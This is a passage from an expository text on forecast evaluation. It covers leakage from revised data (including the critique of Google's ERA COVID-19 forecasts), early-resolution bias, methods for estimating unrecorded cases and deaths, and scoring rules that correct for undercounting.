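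Misleading date labels can also cause leakage. In *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, Alfalah (2026) studied the weather-based forecasts that traders use in Britain's electricity auctions. Archives label each forecast with the time its weather model started running, but the forecast comes out hours later. Alfalah took the latest forecast labelled before each auction closed. At one of the two auctions studied, that forecast was still unpublished at closing on more than 99 per cent of days for six of the ten weather-model set-ups. Using the unpublished forecasts changed apparent accuracy by between −9 and +24 per cent, so a leak doesn't always make a method look better, and researchers have to measure its effect.

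### Google's COVID-19 forecasts

The most prominent case is Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system that writes scientific software. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A language model writes a program, the system runs and scores it, and the model rewrites it to try to improve the score. A search algorithm decides which versions to develop further. *Nature* published the study in May 2026.

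One of its tests was to forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024/25 season, for the current week and the three after it. For each stretch of the season, ERA searched for a program that did well on the preceding six weeks and used it for the next forecasts. The benchmark was the CDC's ensemble, which combines forecasts that research teams submitted in real time. ERA's average weighted interval score was 25.9, against 29.1 for the ensemble, an improvement of 11 per cent.

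The research teams had worked each week with the figures published by then, but ERA used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the entire season. Aygün and colleagues acknowledged in their methods section that this ignored possible differences from the data available on each forecast date. Elsewhere they attributed the improvement to better accuracy "rather than statistical artifacts".

ERA also used the May data to compute the scores that guided its search. A program that relies entirely on the latest figure does well when that figure has already been corrected, but badly when half the hospitals have yet to report. The search could therefore have favoured programs poorly suited to live use.

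A forecaster at the University of Virginia saw the risk when Google first released the study. The blog post *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025) noted that agencies often fill in or correct their reports later, and that models with strong results on past data had failed in real time.

In August 2026, Johannes Bracher, lead author of the paper on the weighted interval score, and Sebastian Funk tested this explanation in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*. Using forecasts that Google's team gave them, they grouped the 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the last figure available to live forecasters later changed. For each group, they divided ERA's average score by the ensemble's, so a value below 1 means ERA did better.

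| Later change in the last figure | Share of cases | ERA's score relative to the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where live forecasters had nearly correct data, ERA had no lead at all. Its lead was largest where their data were furthest off.

A few cases had a large influence on the total. In the nine with the largest absolute revisions, ERA averaged 88 and the ensemble 189, which accounts for 20 per cent of the overall difference. Removing those nine would cut ERA's improvement from 11 to about 9 per cent. Another 28 per cent of the difference came from the forecasts dated 28 December 2024, when holiday reporting makes early figures especially unreliable. (The two shares may overlap.)

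Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the whole gain. But weeks with small revisions may also be easy to forecast, so that any two good methods tie. ERA also kept a lead of 5 to 10 per cent in the middle rows of the table, and the table can't show how much of that was skill. Bracher and Funk compared existing forecasts, and to settle the question someone would have to rerun ERA on archived data.

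Their explanation is still much more convincing. ERA's advantage grew with the size of both percentage revisions, which tend to be large where there are few patients, and absolute revisions, which tend to be large where there are many. Its relative score was 1.01 when the last figure changed by no more than one admission and 0.81 when it changed by more than 25. Plots of the nine extreme cases also show that the ensemble started from figures that were later corrected, while ERA started from the corrected ones.

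ERA also had no lead in a short test at the end of the season. On three forecast dates in April 2025, the main ERA model scored 14.39, worse than the ensemble's 12.85. Some of the other programs ERA wrote beat the ensemble on those dates, the best with a score of 11.63, but three weeks are too few to say much about any of them.

Bracher and Funk say in their manuscript that they will link to any reply from Aygün and colleagues, but it contains no such link. The two critics still call it impressive that ERA matched the ensemble, which is a hard benchmark.

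### A season of live forecasts

Google then entered a revised version of the system in the live forecasting challenges for the 2025/26 season. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that this version consistently matched or beat the CDC's ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in infants. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that it had the best average accuracy over the season for all three diseases.

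Google submitted these forecasts before the data were revised, so the forecasts could not have benefited from the revisions. The influenza forecasts began in November 2025 and covered every state (Google Research, 2026). Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician who runs the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19, consulted on the project and co-wrote the study. This is a conflict of interest, but a limited one, because the forecasts went to public platforms in advance and other people can score them.

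The live results and the criticism of the earlier test are compatible. Bracher and Funk showed that the 2024/25 comparison was poor evidence that ERA beat the ensemble, which leaves open how well the system can forecast. The system also changed from picking one program for each period in 2024/25 to combining the forecasts of several in 2025/26. Combining forecasts often helps because the errors of different methods partly cancel. Relative performance can also vary a lot between seasons, so a method that tied with the ensemble in one winter may beat it in another.

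The size of the live advantage can't be compared directly with the disputed 11 per cent, because Google Research's rankings use the logarithm of the number of admissions. On a log scale, forecasting 110 admissions when the actual number is 100 is as bad as forecasting 1,100 when it is 1,000. In raw counts, the second error is ten times as large, so populous states dominate the average.

### Which methods gain the most

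Testing forecasting methods on revised data can distort their rankings as well as exaggerate their accuracy, because evidence from COVID-19 suggests that revisions improve some methods' scores by a larger proportion than others'. McDonald, Bien and colleagues, in *Can Auxiliary Indicators Improve COVID-19 Forecasting and Hotspot Prediction?*, tested whether extra data, such as Google searches and insurance claims, improve forecasts of case rates. They ran each method once on the data available at the time and once on revised data.

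For forecasts seven days ahead, every method's weighted interval score was at least 8 per cent worse with the data available at the time than with the revised data. The difference shrank for longer forecasts, which depend less on the last few days of data. Even a method that used only past case rates did worse, because those rates are revised too.

Two of the extra series, from different companies, measured the percentage of outpatient visits that were mainly about COVID-like symptoms. Forecasts based on either series were about equally accurate on consolidated data, but their accuracy differed substantially on the data available at the time, because the companies' records became complete at different speeds. A researcher with only the consolidated data would have told a health department that it could buy either series.

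The effect also depends on the task. One of these two series was the least harmed by the switch to real-time data when used to forecast case rates, but among the most harmed when used to predict where cases would surge.

Delays can similarly wipe out the value of an early signal. In *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*, Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026) at the UK Health Security Agency give the example of a signal that runs two weeks ahead of hospital admissions but takes a week to appear, so it gives one week's warning. They regard results from consolidated data as a best case.

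Economists have known about this problem for decades. Alfalah cites a 2002 paper by Stark and Croushore, which showed that forecast errors can look deceptively low when researchers use revised data. But Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, found that the effect was mostly small when they forecast US inflation with eight methods, using the data available at the time and then today's revised data. The agencies had revised each monthly figure for payroll employment 12.9 times on average and each figure for gross domestic product (GDP) 10.3 times. Yet only one of 24 comparisons between the two kinds of data showed a significant difference, which Agyekum and Obese attributed to a numerical fault.

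The number of revisions is a poor guide to how much they distort a test. Despite the many revisions, the first and latest estimates of annual payroll growth typically differed by only about 0.4 percentage points. The consumer price index, which was both the forecast target and one of the main inputs, hardly changed. Hospital admissions are a much harder case because the revised series is both the target and the most important input.

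Data revisions can change the ranking of methods even when the revisions' average effect is small. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, of three of the methods when forecasting inflation a year ahead.

| Method | Data available at the time | Revised data |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips curve (inflation and unemployment only) | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Linear regression on nine indicators | 2.17 | 1.78 |
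| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) | 1.30 | 1.45 |

The regression beat the Phillips curve with revised data but lost to it with the data available at the time. Gradient boosting did better without the revisions, which is another sign that leakage can either raise or lower a model's measured accuracy.

Changes of scale in the data may explain part of these differences. Agyekum and Obese report that one estimate of annual GDP growth changed by 15.1 percentage points, which they link to a 2023 overhaul of the national accounts. Ordinary corrections are rarely close to that large. Agencies sometimes change the base year of a series, which rescales every value, and a growth rate calculated from an old value on one scale and a new value on another is meaningless. Ahmed's protocol guards against this by taking both values from the same vintage. If scale changes did affect the GDP series,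 part of the regression's apparent loss comes from how the researchers assembled the data.

The same doubt applies to their most striking result. On revised data, a method called a random forest relied more on a second price index, for personal consumption, than on any other input. On the data available at the time, it barely used that index, whose importance fell from 0.78 to 0.04 on the researchers' measure. Annual growth in this index also changed by up to 11 percentage points between vintages.

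### Events that happen early

The data collection date also affects which questions are in the test. Kalshi's measles contracts, for example, can settle as Yes during the year, but as No only after it ends. Anyone who collects the settled contracts in September will find only Yes answers.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, shows that scoring only the questions that have resolved so far makes good forecasters look badly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a probability of 30 per cent on 100 questions about whether something will happen within a year and 100 about whether something will happen within ten years. After five years, all the one-year questions have resolved, 30 as Yes and 70 as No. If the risk is constant over time, about 16 of the ten-year questions have also resolved as Yes, and the other 84 are still open. Of the 116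 resolved questions, 46 are Yes, or 40 per cent, so the forecaster seems to have underestimated the risk.

Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew every probability exactly. The forecasts looked too low at every date except the last, when all the deadlines had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions collected from Metaculus in August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines after the collection date, such as one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the share of Yes answers by 1.47 percentage points at a given forecast probability.

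To remove the bias, a researcher leaves out every question whose deadline has not yet passed, even if the answer is already known. Including those known answers would skew the score because the unresolved questions that would balance them can't be scored yet. Metaculus adjusts for this bias in its public track record.

This bias raises the share of Yes answers and an undercount lowers it, so each can hide the other. If the source in the example recorded only 60 per cent of events, the one-year questions would give 18 Yes answers and 82 No answers, and the ten-year questions about 10 Yes answers. The combined share would be 28 out of 110, or 25 per cent. The undercount alone would give 18 per cent, so adding the other bias would bring the result closer to the forecast of 30 per cent and make the calibration plot look better.

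### Remedies and their limits

Collecting forecasts live, as ForecastBench and Metaculus do, is the most reliable protection against leakage. It also prevents a language model from using later figures that it learned in training, which no archive can remove. Ahmed suggests storing a timestamped digital fingerprint of each forecast so that nobody can change it unnoticed. Live tests are slow, however, and a test of influenza forecasts covers only one season a year. Live collection also doesn't prevent the bias caused by events that happen early. The Metaculus forecasts were all live, and the bias arose when someone gathered the answers.

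Researchers can run faster tests by using archives of old vintages. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps ALFRED, an archive of US economic data, and similar archives exist for COVID-19 data. Researchers have to use the right vintage at every stage, including when choosing between candidate models, which ERA did thousands of times. Archives also have gaps, and Ahmed warns that the oldest value in an archive may not be the first one published, because some series were added after years of revisions.

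When an archive overwrites old values, Alfalah recommends using only forecasts that had stopped changing before the decision deadline. This can mean relying on older information than traders had, but it can't give the model later information. Mellor and colleagues describe another workaround, where researchers left out the latest four days of wastewater measurements to imitate the time laboratories need. This reproduces a steady delay, but not a correction that the laboratory made a month later.

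The answers also need a fixed date. If a tester scores a whole season on the data as they stand in May, the October figures have had seven months to be revised and the April figures a few weeks. Ahmed's rule of scoring every figure at the same age removes that difference. A forecast then can't be scored until its answer reaches that age, and Ahmed advises against using the latest available value in the meantime.

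A test that follows all these rules still measures forecasts against the official record. ERA predicted confirmed COVID-19 admissions, which leave out hospital patients who had COVID-19 but were never tested. Neither archived vintages nor nowcasts can recover events that never enter the record. Aygün and colleagues also replaced missing values in the series with zeros so that the programs would run, which made a state that had not reported look like one without patients. Archived vintages would not have corrected that choice.

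## Estimating events that were never recorded

In the measles province, the ministry never recorded 400 of the 1,000 cases. Epidemiologists can estimate how many cases an official count missed, but they need information from outside that count, such as a blood survey or a second list of patients.

### Why recorded counts are not enough

Suppose the true count is Poisson with mean λ, and an agency records each event independently with probability a. If the agency records r events, the true number n could be r or anything above it. Adding up the probabilities for every possible n gives

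P(R = r) = Σ [exp(−λ) λⁿ / n!] × [n! / (r! (n − r)!)] aʳ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

The two n! terms cancel. Everything that doesn't depend on n can move outside the sum, which leaves exp(−λ)(aλ)ʳ/r! multiplied by the sum of [λ(1 − a)]ᵐ/m! over every possible number of missed events, m. That sum equals exp(λ(1 − a)), so

P(R = r) = exp(−aλ) (aλ)ʳ / r!.

The distribution of recorded counts depends only on the product of the event rate λ and the ascertainment rate a. An average of 1,000 cases with a = 0.6 gives the same distribution as an average of 2,000 with a = 0.3. A thousand months of data would show that the product is close to 600, but not which pair produced it. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, note that the recorded mean is also aλ under the negative binomial distribution, which allows counts to vary more than the Poisson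 does.

### Multipliers

The simplest correction divides the recorded count by the estimated probability of passing each stage on the way into the record:

estimated true count = R / (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …).

The CDC bases its estimates of the influenza burden on FluSurv-NET, a network of hospitals that serves about 9 per cent of the US population and reports patients who test positive for flu. A patient with flu goes uncounted if nobody orders a test or if the test misses the virus. In *Estimating Influenza Disease Burden from Population-Based Surveillance Data in the United States* (2015), Reed, Chaves and colleagues therefore multiply the reported count by 1 / (share of patients tested × test sensitivity), where sensitivity is the probability that an infected person tests positive. If doctors test 35 per cent of older patients and the tests detect 55 per cent of infections, the hospitals find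 19 per cent of older flu patients, and each reported patient represents about 5.2 patients with flu.

Health departments checked the records of nearly 8,000 patients admitted with respiratory infections over two winters to estimate the share tested. The resulting multipliers were 2.1 for children, 3.2 for adults under 65 and 5.3 for older people. In the first winter, the multiplier for older people ranged from 2.2 at one site to 11.6 at another.

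The CDC applies the corrected admission rates to the whole population, then multiplies by the number of illnesses and deaths per admission. Its figure for how many people with flu see a doctor comes from a 2010 survey.

The key assumption is that doctors are as likely to test a patient with flu as any other patient with a respiratory infection. If they recognise likely flu cases and test those first, the multiplier is too high. Reed and colleagues also found that patients who died were less likely to have been tested than those who survived, which would make the estimate of deaths too low.

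Multipliers often fail because they are out of date. In September 2018, the CDC's director said that flu had killed 80,000 Americans the previous winter. WUSF (2018) reported that officials called the figure preliminary but did not expect it to fall. That December, the CDC's *Past Seasons Estimated Influenza Disease Burden* gave 79,000 deaths, with a 95 per cent interval from 69,000 to 99,000. The final estimate, in the CDC's *Estimated Flu-Related Illnesses, Medical Visits, Hospitalizations, and Deaths in the United States*, is 52,000, well below that interval.

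The estimate fell mainly because of new information about testing. Data on testing practices take about two years to arrive, so the early estimates used testing rates from previous seasons. Doctors had tested more patients than before, so hospitals had missed fewer cases. The final interval, from 37,000 to 95,000, is about twice as wide as the first one, which suggests that the first left out much of the uncertainty about testing.

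An old multiplier is no help when the ascertainment rate has just changed, which is when forecasters most need a correction.

Even counts of deaths that doctors must report by law need correction. States reported 290 flu deaths among children in the 2024–25 season, but CDC's *2024–2025 Influenza Season Summary* estimates that there were 790. This implies an ascertainment rate of 0.37. The rate for 2017–18 was similar, at 0.36, based on 188 reported child deaths and an estimated 526.

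### Antibody surveys

Many infections leave antibodies in the blood, even in people who had no symptoms or never saw a doctor. Researchers can test a random sample of residents for these antibodies and estimate, without using the official count, how many people have been infected.

They have to correct the result because no test is perfect. Let π be the share of people who have been infected, Se the test's sensitivity and Sp its specificity, which is the probability that it is negative for someone who has never been infected. The share of positive tests is then

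p = π × Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp).

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose 4 per cent of a sample test positive on a test with 90 per cent sensitivity and 98 per cent specificity. The corrected share is 0.02/0.88, or 2.3 per cent. In a province of a million people, that means about 22,700 infections instead of 40,000. If the ministry had recorded 10,000 cases, its ascertainment rate would be 0.44 instead of 0.25.

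When few people have been infected, a small error in the test's specificity can greatly change the estimate. If the specificity were 97 per cent instead of 98, the corrected share would be 1.1 per cent, half as large. At 96 per cent it would be zero, because false positives would explain every positive result. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With a sample of 2,000 people and a specificity of exactly 98 per cent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 1.3 to 3.2 per cent.

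The method also assumes that the sample resembles the population. The estimate will be too high if people who suspect they were infected are more eager to take part, and too low if antibodies have faded since the infection. Vaccination can make a survey uninformative. For example, standard measles antibody tests are also positive for most vaccinated people.

A survey of infections doesn't show how many people died. *High SARS-CoV-2 seroincidence but low excess COVID mortality in Sierra Leone* reports widespread infection but only about 6,900 excess deaths (range 1,500 to 15,000) among people over 30 in 2020–22. Multiplying the infections by a fatality rate from a country with an older population would probably have given a much higher estimate.

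### Capture-recapture

Zoologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and checking how many animals in a second catch are marked. Epidemiologists apply the same method to two incomplete lists of patients, such as a ministry's notifications and a set of laboratory results.

Suppose the first list has 200 cases, the second has 150, and 60 are on both. The first list contains 60/150, or 40 per cent, of the cases on the second. If being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, the first list should also contain about 40 per cent of all cases, so the total is about 200/0.4 = 500. Researchers often use Chapman's version of this calculation, which is less biased when the numbers are small. With L₁ and L₂ as the lengths of the lists and m as the overlap, it is

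(L₁ + 1)(L₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = (201 × 151)/61 − 1 ≈ 497.

The lists contain 290 different people, so about 207 of the estimated 497 cases are on neither. The first list contains 200 of the 497, or about 40 per cent.

The estimate is too low if people on one list are more likely than others to be on the second, which statisticians call positive dependence. Suppose there really are 500 cases, half of them severe. A severe case has a 70 per cent chance of being on the first list and a 50 per cent chance of being on the second, while a mild case has a 10 per cent chance of being on each. On average, the first list has 175 severe and 25 mild cases and the second has 125 and 25, so the lists are still 200 and 150 cases long. But the expected overlap is now

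250 × 0.7 × 0.5 + 250 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 90.

Chapman's formula then gives about 333 cases instead of 500, and the first list appears to be 60 per cent complete instead of 40. The formula divides by the overlap, so any overlap beyond what chance would produce lowers the estimate. If the files record severity, a researcher can estimate severe and mild cases separately and recover the right total, but can't do this for a trait that nobody recorded. Negative dependence, which can arise when patients use either public or private clinics but rarely both, raises the estimate.

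Durusoy and Karababa (2010), in *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey*, applied the method to lists from 2003. Laboratories found 560 people with hepatitis A, doctors notified the health authority of 587, and 177 were on both lists. The estimated total was 1,852, so doctors had notified about 32 per cent of cases. If a positive test made doctors more likely to notify a case, the true share was lower.

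For measles, doctors notified 272 cases and laboratories found five, but no case was on both lists. Chapman's formula would still have given an estimate of 1,637 cases, but Durusoy and Karababa sensibly didn't calculate one. About three quarters of the notified patients had gone to health centres that did no laboratory testing for measles, so they had little chance of appearing on both lists.

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that the same hospital doctors sometimes supply both lists, and recommends using at least three sources. A third list lets researchers estimate some of the dependence between the lists, but they still have to assume something about the people on no list.

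Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, show how much that assumption can matter. They studied people in England who used opiates or crack cocaine in 2009–10, with lists of those in drug treatment, those arrested for possession and those on probation. The lists contained 192,551 people. Four models reproduced every overlap exactly but gave very different totals:

| Assumption | Estimated total |
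|---|---|
| Treatment and probation are unrelated among people not arrested | 288,000 |
| Arrest and probation are unrelated among people not in treatment | 373,200 |
| Treatment and arrest are unrelated among people not on probation | 404,000 |
| Any two lists may be related, but equally strongly for people on and off the third | 927,000 |

The usual rule for choosing a model selects the last one, which would mean that 2.7 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 used these drugs. Experts considered that infeasible. Part of the problem is that the police and probation services refer people to treatment. When someone joins a second list through a referral, the overlap reflects how the services work together and is little help in estimating how many drug users neither service has met.

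Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield argue in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) that every capture-recapture estimate depends on an untestable assumption about how the people on the lists relate to the people who are on none of them. They advise researchers who cannot justify such an assumption not to publish an estimate.

### Excess mortality

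Excess mortality is the number of deaths from all causes during a crisis minus the number expected without it. Calculating it requires total deaths before and during the crisis but not the cause of each death, so it avoids disputes such as whether measles killed the infants in Pennsylvania. But it depends on an estimate of expected deaths, which nobody can observe.

After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the government at first counted 64 deaths. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* attributes the difficulty of counting deaths partly to doctors' unfamiliarity with certifying them after a disaster. The storm also killed people who could not get medicine or treatment. The government later raised the official toll to 2,975.

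Before that revision, researchers had asked 3,299 households about deaths in the family. In *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, Kishore and Marqués estimate 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017, with a 95 per cent interval from 793 to 8,498. The Harvard FXB Center (2018) explains that the interval is so wide because the survey found only 38 deaths after the storm. The death rate was 62 per cent above the previous year's, so about 23 of the 38 would have been expected without the storm, and the estimate depends on the other 15 or so. Chance alone can easily move a count of 38 up or down by 12. Scaling 15 plus or minus 12 up to the island's population gives almost exactly the published interval.

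The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, because nobody was left to answer. Adjusting for household size raised the estimate to 5,740, with an interval from 1,506 to 9,889, according to Weather Underground. The later official figure of 2,975 lies inside both intervals, while the original 64 is far below both. The survey was therefore strong evidence that the first count was much too low, though it left the true number very uncertain.

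Simply comparing deaths with the year before gives a smaller figure. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* counts 18,510 death certificates between mid-September 2017 and March 2018, 1,650 more than in the same months a year earlier. But many people left the island after the storm, and a smaller population should have fewer deaths. If 5 per cent had left and their death rate was average, expected deaths would fall from 16,860 to 16,017 and the excess would rise to 2,493.

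The World Health Organization (WHO) used the method to estimate the toll of the COVID-19 pandemic. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) put it at 14.83 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, with a 95 per cent interval from 13.23 to 16.58 million. Countries had reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths. The estimate includes people who died because hospitals were full and subtracts deaths that the pandemic prevented, for example by reducing the spread of influenza.

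Only 100 of the WHO's 194 member states had complete monthly death figures. For countries with no data, a model used factors such as income, test results and the reported COVID-19 death rate to predict deaths. The estimates for those countries therefore depend partly on the official counts that the method was supposed to replace.

India accounts for almost a third of the total, with 4.74 million excess deaths (interval 3.31 to 6.45 million). The WHO had pandemic death figures for 17 of the country's 36 states and union territories, and assumed that these places accounted for the same share of national deaths as before the pandemic. India's government rejected the estimate, objecting that the WHO used a model when the country had its own death registrations, and that the state figures came partly from websites and news reports. Msemburi and colleagues answer doubts about the figure by noting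 that it is consistent with other studies that used different data.

The estimate of excess deaths depends heavily on the states' assumed share of national deaths. Suppose a group of states normally has 60 per cent of a country's deaths, and it records 6.6 million in a year when the country would expect 10 million. The estimated national total is 6.6 million/0.60 = 11 million, an excess of 1 million. If the pandemic hit those states harder and their share was really 62 per cent, the total is about 10.65 million and the excess only about 650,000. The two-point error in the share inflates the excess by more than half. Agreement with other studies makes a large error less likely, though studies can share the same weakness.

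Estimates can go wrong even where registration is good. For Germany, the WHO first calculated 195,000 excess deaths, with an interval from 161,000 to 229,000. It had raised the death counts for 2016 to 2018 to allow for missing registrations, which made deaths in 2019 look unusually low. A flexible curve fitted to these figures predicted too few deaths for 2020 and 2021. With unadjusted data and a straight line, the estimate fell to 122,000, with an interval from 101,000 to 143,000 that does not overlap the first.

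*Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* puts excess deaths worldwide at 15.86 million for the two years, only 7 per cent more than the WHO's estimate. But for 2020 alone, it estimates 5.89 million (interval 5.48 to 6.44 million), while the WHO estimates 4.47 million (3.91 to 5.07 million). These intervals don't overlap either. Each covers the uncertainty within one method, which can be smaller than the difference between two methods.

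### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model describes the true counts and the recording process together. Stoner and colleagues used one for tuberculosis in 557 regions of Brazil from 2012 to 2014. In the first layer, a region's true number of cases follows a Poisson distribution whose mean depends on location and on factors such as unemployment and crowded housing. In the second layer, the probability that a case is recorded depends on how quickly local patients start treatment, which indicates how well the region's tuberculosis programme is resourced.

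Differences between regions help to show where reporting is better or worse, but estimating the overall level of reporting requires outside information. Stoner and colleagues supplied it as a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before the model is fitted to the data. The WHO had estimated that Brazil detected 91, 84 and 87 per cent of tuberculosis cases in the three years. They centred the prior on 88 per cent, with a 95 per cent range from about 69 to 96 per cent.

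In the model, cases were about two thirds as likely to be reported in regions where few patients started treatment within a day as in regions where nearly all did. The results also suggested that tens of thousands of cases might have gone unrecorded each year. An official could use the regional results to decide where to improve surveillance first, which a single national multiplier would not allow.

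If the prior is narrow and centred on the wrong value, the corrected counts will be wrong too, and checking the model's fit to the data won't reveal the error. The model's 95 per cent intervals contained 99.6 per cent of the recorded counts, but a version with twice as much disease and half as much reporting could have fitted those counts just as well.

The data also cannot show whether a factor affects the disease or its reporting. In the Brazilian results, tuberculosis appeared to become less common at the highest levels of crowding. That could be a real difference, or health workers could be missing more cases there.

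In simulations, including some counts known to be complete reduced the error more than using a more confident prior did. A health ministry could get such counts by searching thoroughly for cases in a few districts, but those districts would have to resemble the rest of the country in the ways that affect reporting.

### Correcting a recent count

A recent count needs to be corrected for late reports as well as for cases that are never reported. On 7 April the province's website showed 450 measles cases. Dividing by the ascertainment rate of 0.6 gives 750, which is too low because only 75 per cent of the eventual reports had arrived. The full correction is 450 / (0.75 × 0.6) = 1,000. If the ministry knew only that the ascertainment rate was between 0.5 and 0.7, the estimate could be anywhere from 857 to 1,200, even with a perfect nowcast.

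*Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) describes a model that makes both corrections at once. The model still needs some true counts or an informative prior for the reporting rate.

Corrected counts can therefore take much longer to finalize than recorded ones. By late May 2026, the CDC had estimated at least 24,000 flu deaths for the 2025–26 season (*Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report*, 2026). Such figures usually become final within two years of the first end-of-season estimate, according to the CDC's *Preliminary Estimated Flu Disease Burden 2025-2026 Flu Season*.

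Waiting for the final estimate can change the answer to a forecasting question. If a platform had asked whether flu killed more than 60,000 Americans in 2017–18, the question would have resolved Yes on the December 2018 estimate, whose entire 95 per cent interval was above 60,000, but No on the final estimate.

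## Scoring rules that allow for an undercount

An evaluator who knows roughly what share of events a source records can score forecasts of the true count without observing it. The evaluator can convert each forecast into a forecast of the official figure before scoring it, or adjust the score so that, on average, it equals the score that complete data would have given. The evaluator can also score the forecasts against many plausible values of the true count. All three methods need information about the undercount from outside the record, and a bad estimate of the undercount can rank the wrong forecaster first.

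Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, describes two problems that such methods have to solve. Ordinary proper scores favour forecasters who predict the observations instead of the truth, and they change when the quality of the observations changes. Suppose a village always has a 70 per cent chance of attack, and a forecaster correctly predicts this. If the database starts recording 80 per cent of attacks instead of 60, the forecaster's expected Brier score improves from 0.322 to 0.266, even though the forecasts are no better.

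### Converting the forecast

An observation model describes how true events become recorded ones. In the simplest model, the database records each attack with probability a and never lists a false one. To score a forecast p, the evaluator multiplies it by a and compares the result with the record. Suppose a is 0.6 and the true probability of an attack is 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 becomes 0.42 and has an expected Brier score of 0.244, while a forecast of 0.5 becomes 0.30 and has a worse expected score of 0.258.

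The same method works for counts. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the true number of measles cases in the province will follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1,000. The evaluator draws a possible true count from that forecast, keeps each case with probability 0.6, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting counts form a forecast of the recorded count, centred on 600, which the evaluator can score with any proper scoring rule. To allow for late reports, the evaluator can lower the probability of keeping each case. If 90 per cent of the eventual reports arrive by 30 April, the probability becomes 0.54, and the converted forecast centres on the 540 cases that the ministry's website showed that day.

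If the evaluator is unsure of the ascertainment rate, the simulation can draw it from a range, but this makes forecasters harder to tell apart. The converted forecast has a standard deviation of 24 cases if the rate is fixed at 0.6, and 63 if the rate is drawn from between 0.5 and 0.7. A rival who predicted 1,100 true cases would have a converted forecast centred on 660. With the rate drawn from the range, that is within one standard deviation of the first forecast's centre.

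The scorer also has to apply the same observation model to every forecast. If forecasters could choose their own, someone who predicted 2,000 cases and a reporting rate of 0.3 would get the same score as someone who predicted 1,000 cases and a rate of 0.6, since both imply 600 reported cases.

A similar adjustment from weather forecasting doesn't work. In 2012, Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir proposed replacing each observation with a spread of values around it, to represent measurement error, and scoring the forecast by its distance from that spread. In *Properization* (2018), Brehmer and Gneiting prove that this score is improper, because forecasters score best by adding the measurement error to the distribution they believe.

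Suppose tomorrow's temperature has a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 2, and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 1. If both are normally distributed, the readings have a standard deviation of √(4 + 1) = 2.24, and under an ordinary scoring rule the forecast that scores best has that standard deviation too. Spreading out the reading to account for the error adds the error a second time, so the best-scoring forecast then has a standard deviation of √6 = 2.45, which is further from the correct value of 2. Brehmer and Gneiting suggest leaving the reading unchanged and adding the error to the forecast, so that a forecast with the correct standard deviation of 2 matches the readings.

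Converting the forecast solves only the first of Ferro's problems. The forecaster who correctly says 0.7 still has an expected score of 0.244 with this database and 0.210 with a complete one, so an evaluator can't use these scores to compare years if the recording rate has changed.

### Correcting the score

The evaluator can instead keep the forecast as it is and change the score. Let S(p, 1) be the ordinary score of a forecast p when the event happens, and S(p, 0) its score when it doesn't. The evaluator needs a score A for events that appear in the record and a score B for events that don't.

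If no attack happens, the database never shows one, so B must equal S(p, 0). If an attack does happen, the forecaster gets A with probability a and B otherwise, so aA + (1 − a)B must equal S(p, 1). Solving for A gives

A = [S(p, 1) − (1 − a)S(p, 0)] / a.

Schultheis and Babbar (2021) derive this formula in *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* for a different problem with the same kind of error. People who tag Wikipedia articles rarely add a wrong tag, but they miss many that apply because they can't check hundreds of thousands of possible tags.

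The table uses a village with a 70 per cent chance of attack and a database that records 60 per cent of attacks (a = 0.6), so the database shows an attack 42 per cent of the time. For a forecast of 0.7, the corrected Brier score when an attack is recorded is (0.09 − 0.4 × 0.49)/0.6 = −0.177.

| Forecast | Score if the database shows an attack | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
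| 0.70 | −0.177 | 0.490 | 0.210 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.42 | 0.443 | 0.176 | 0.288 |

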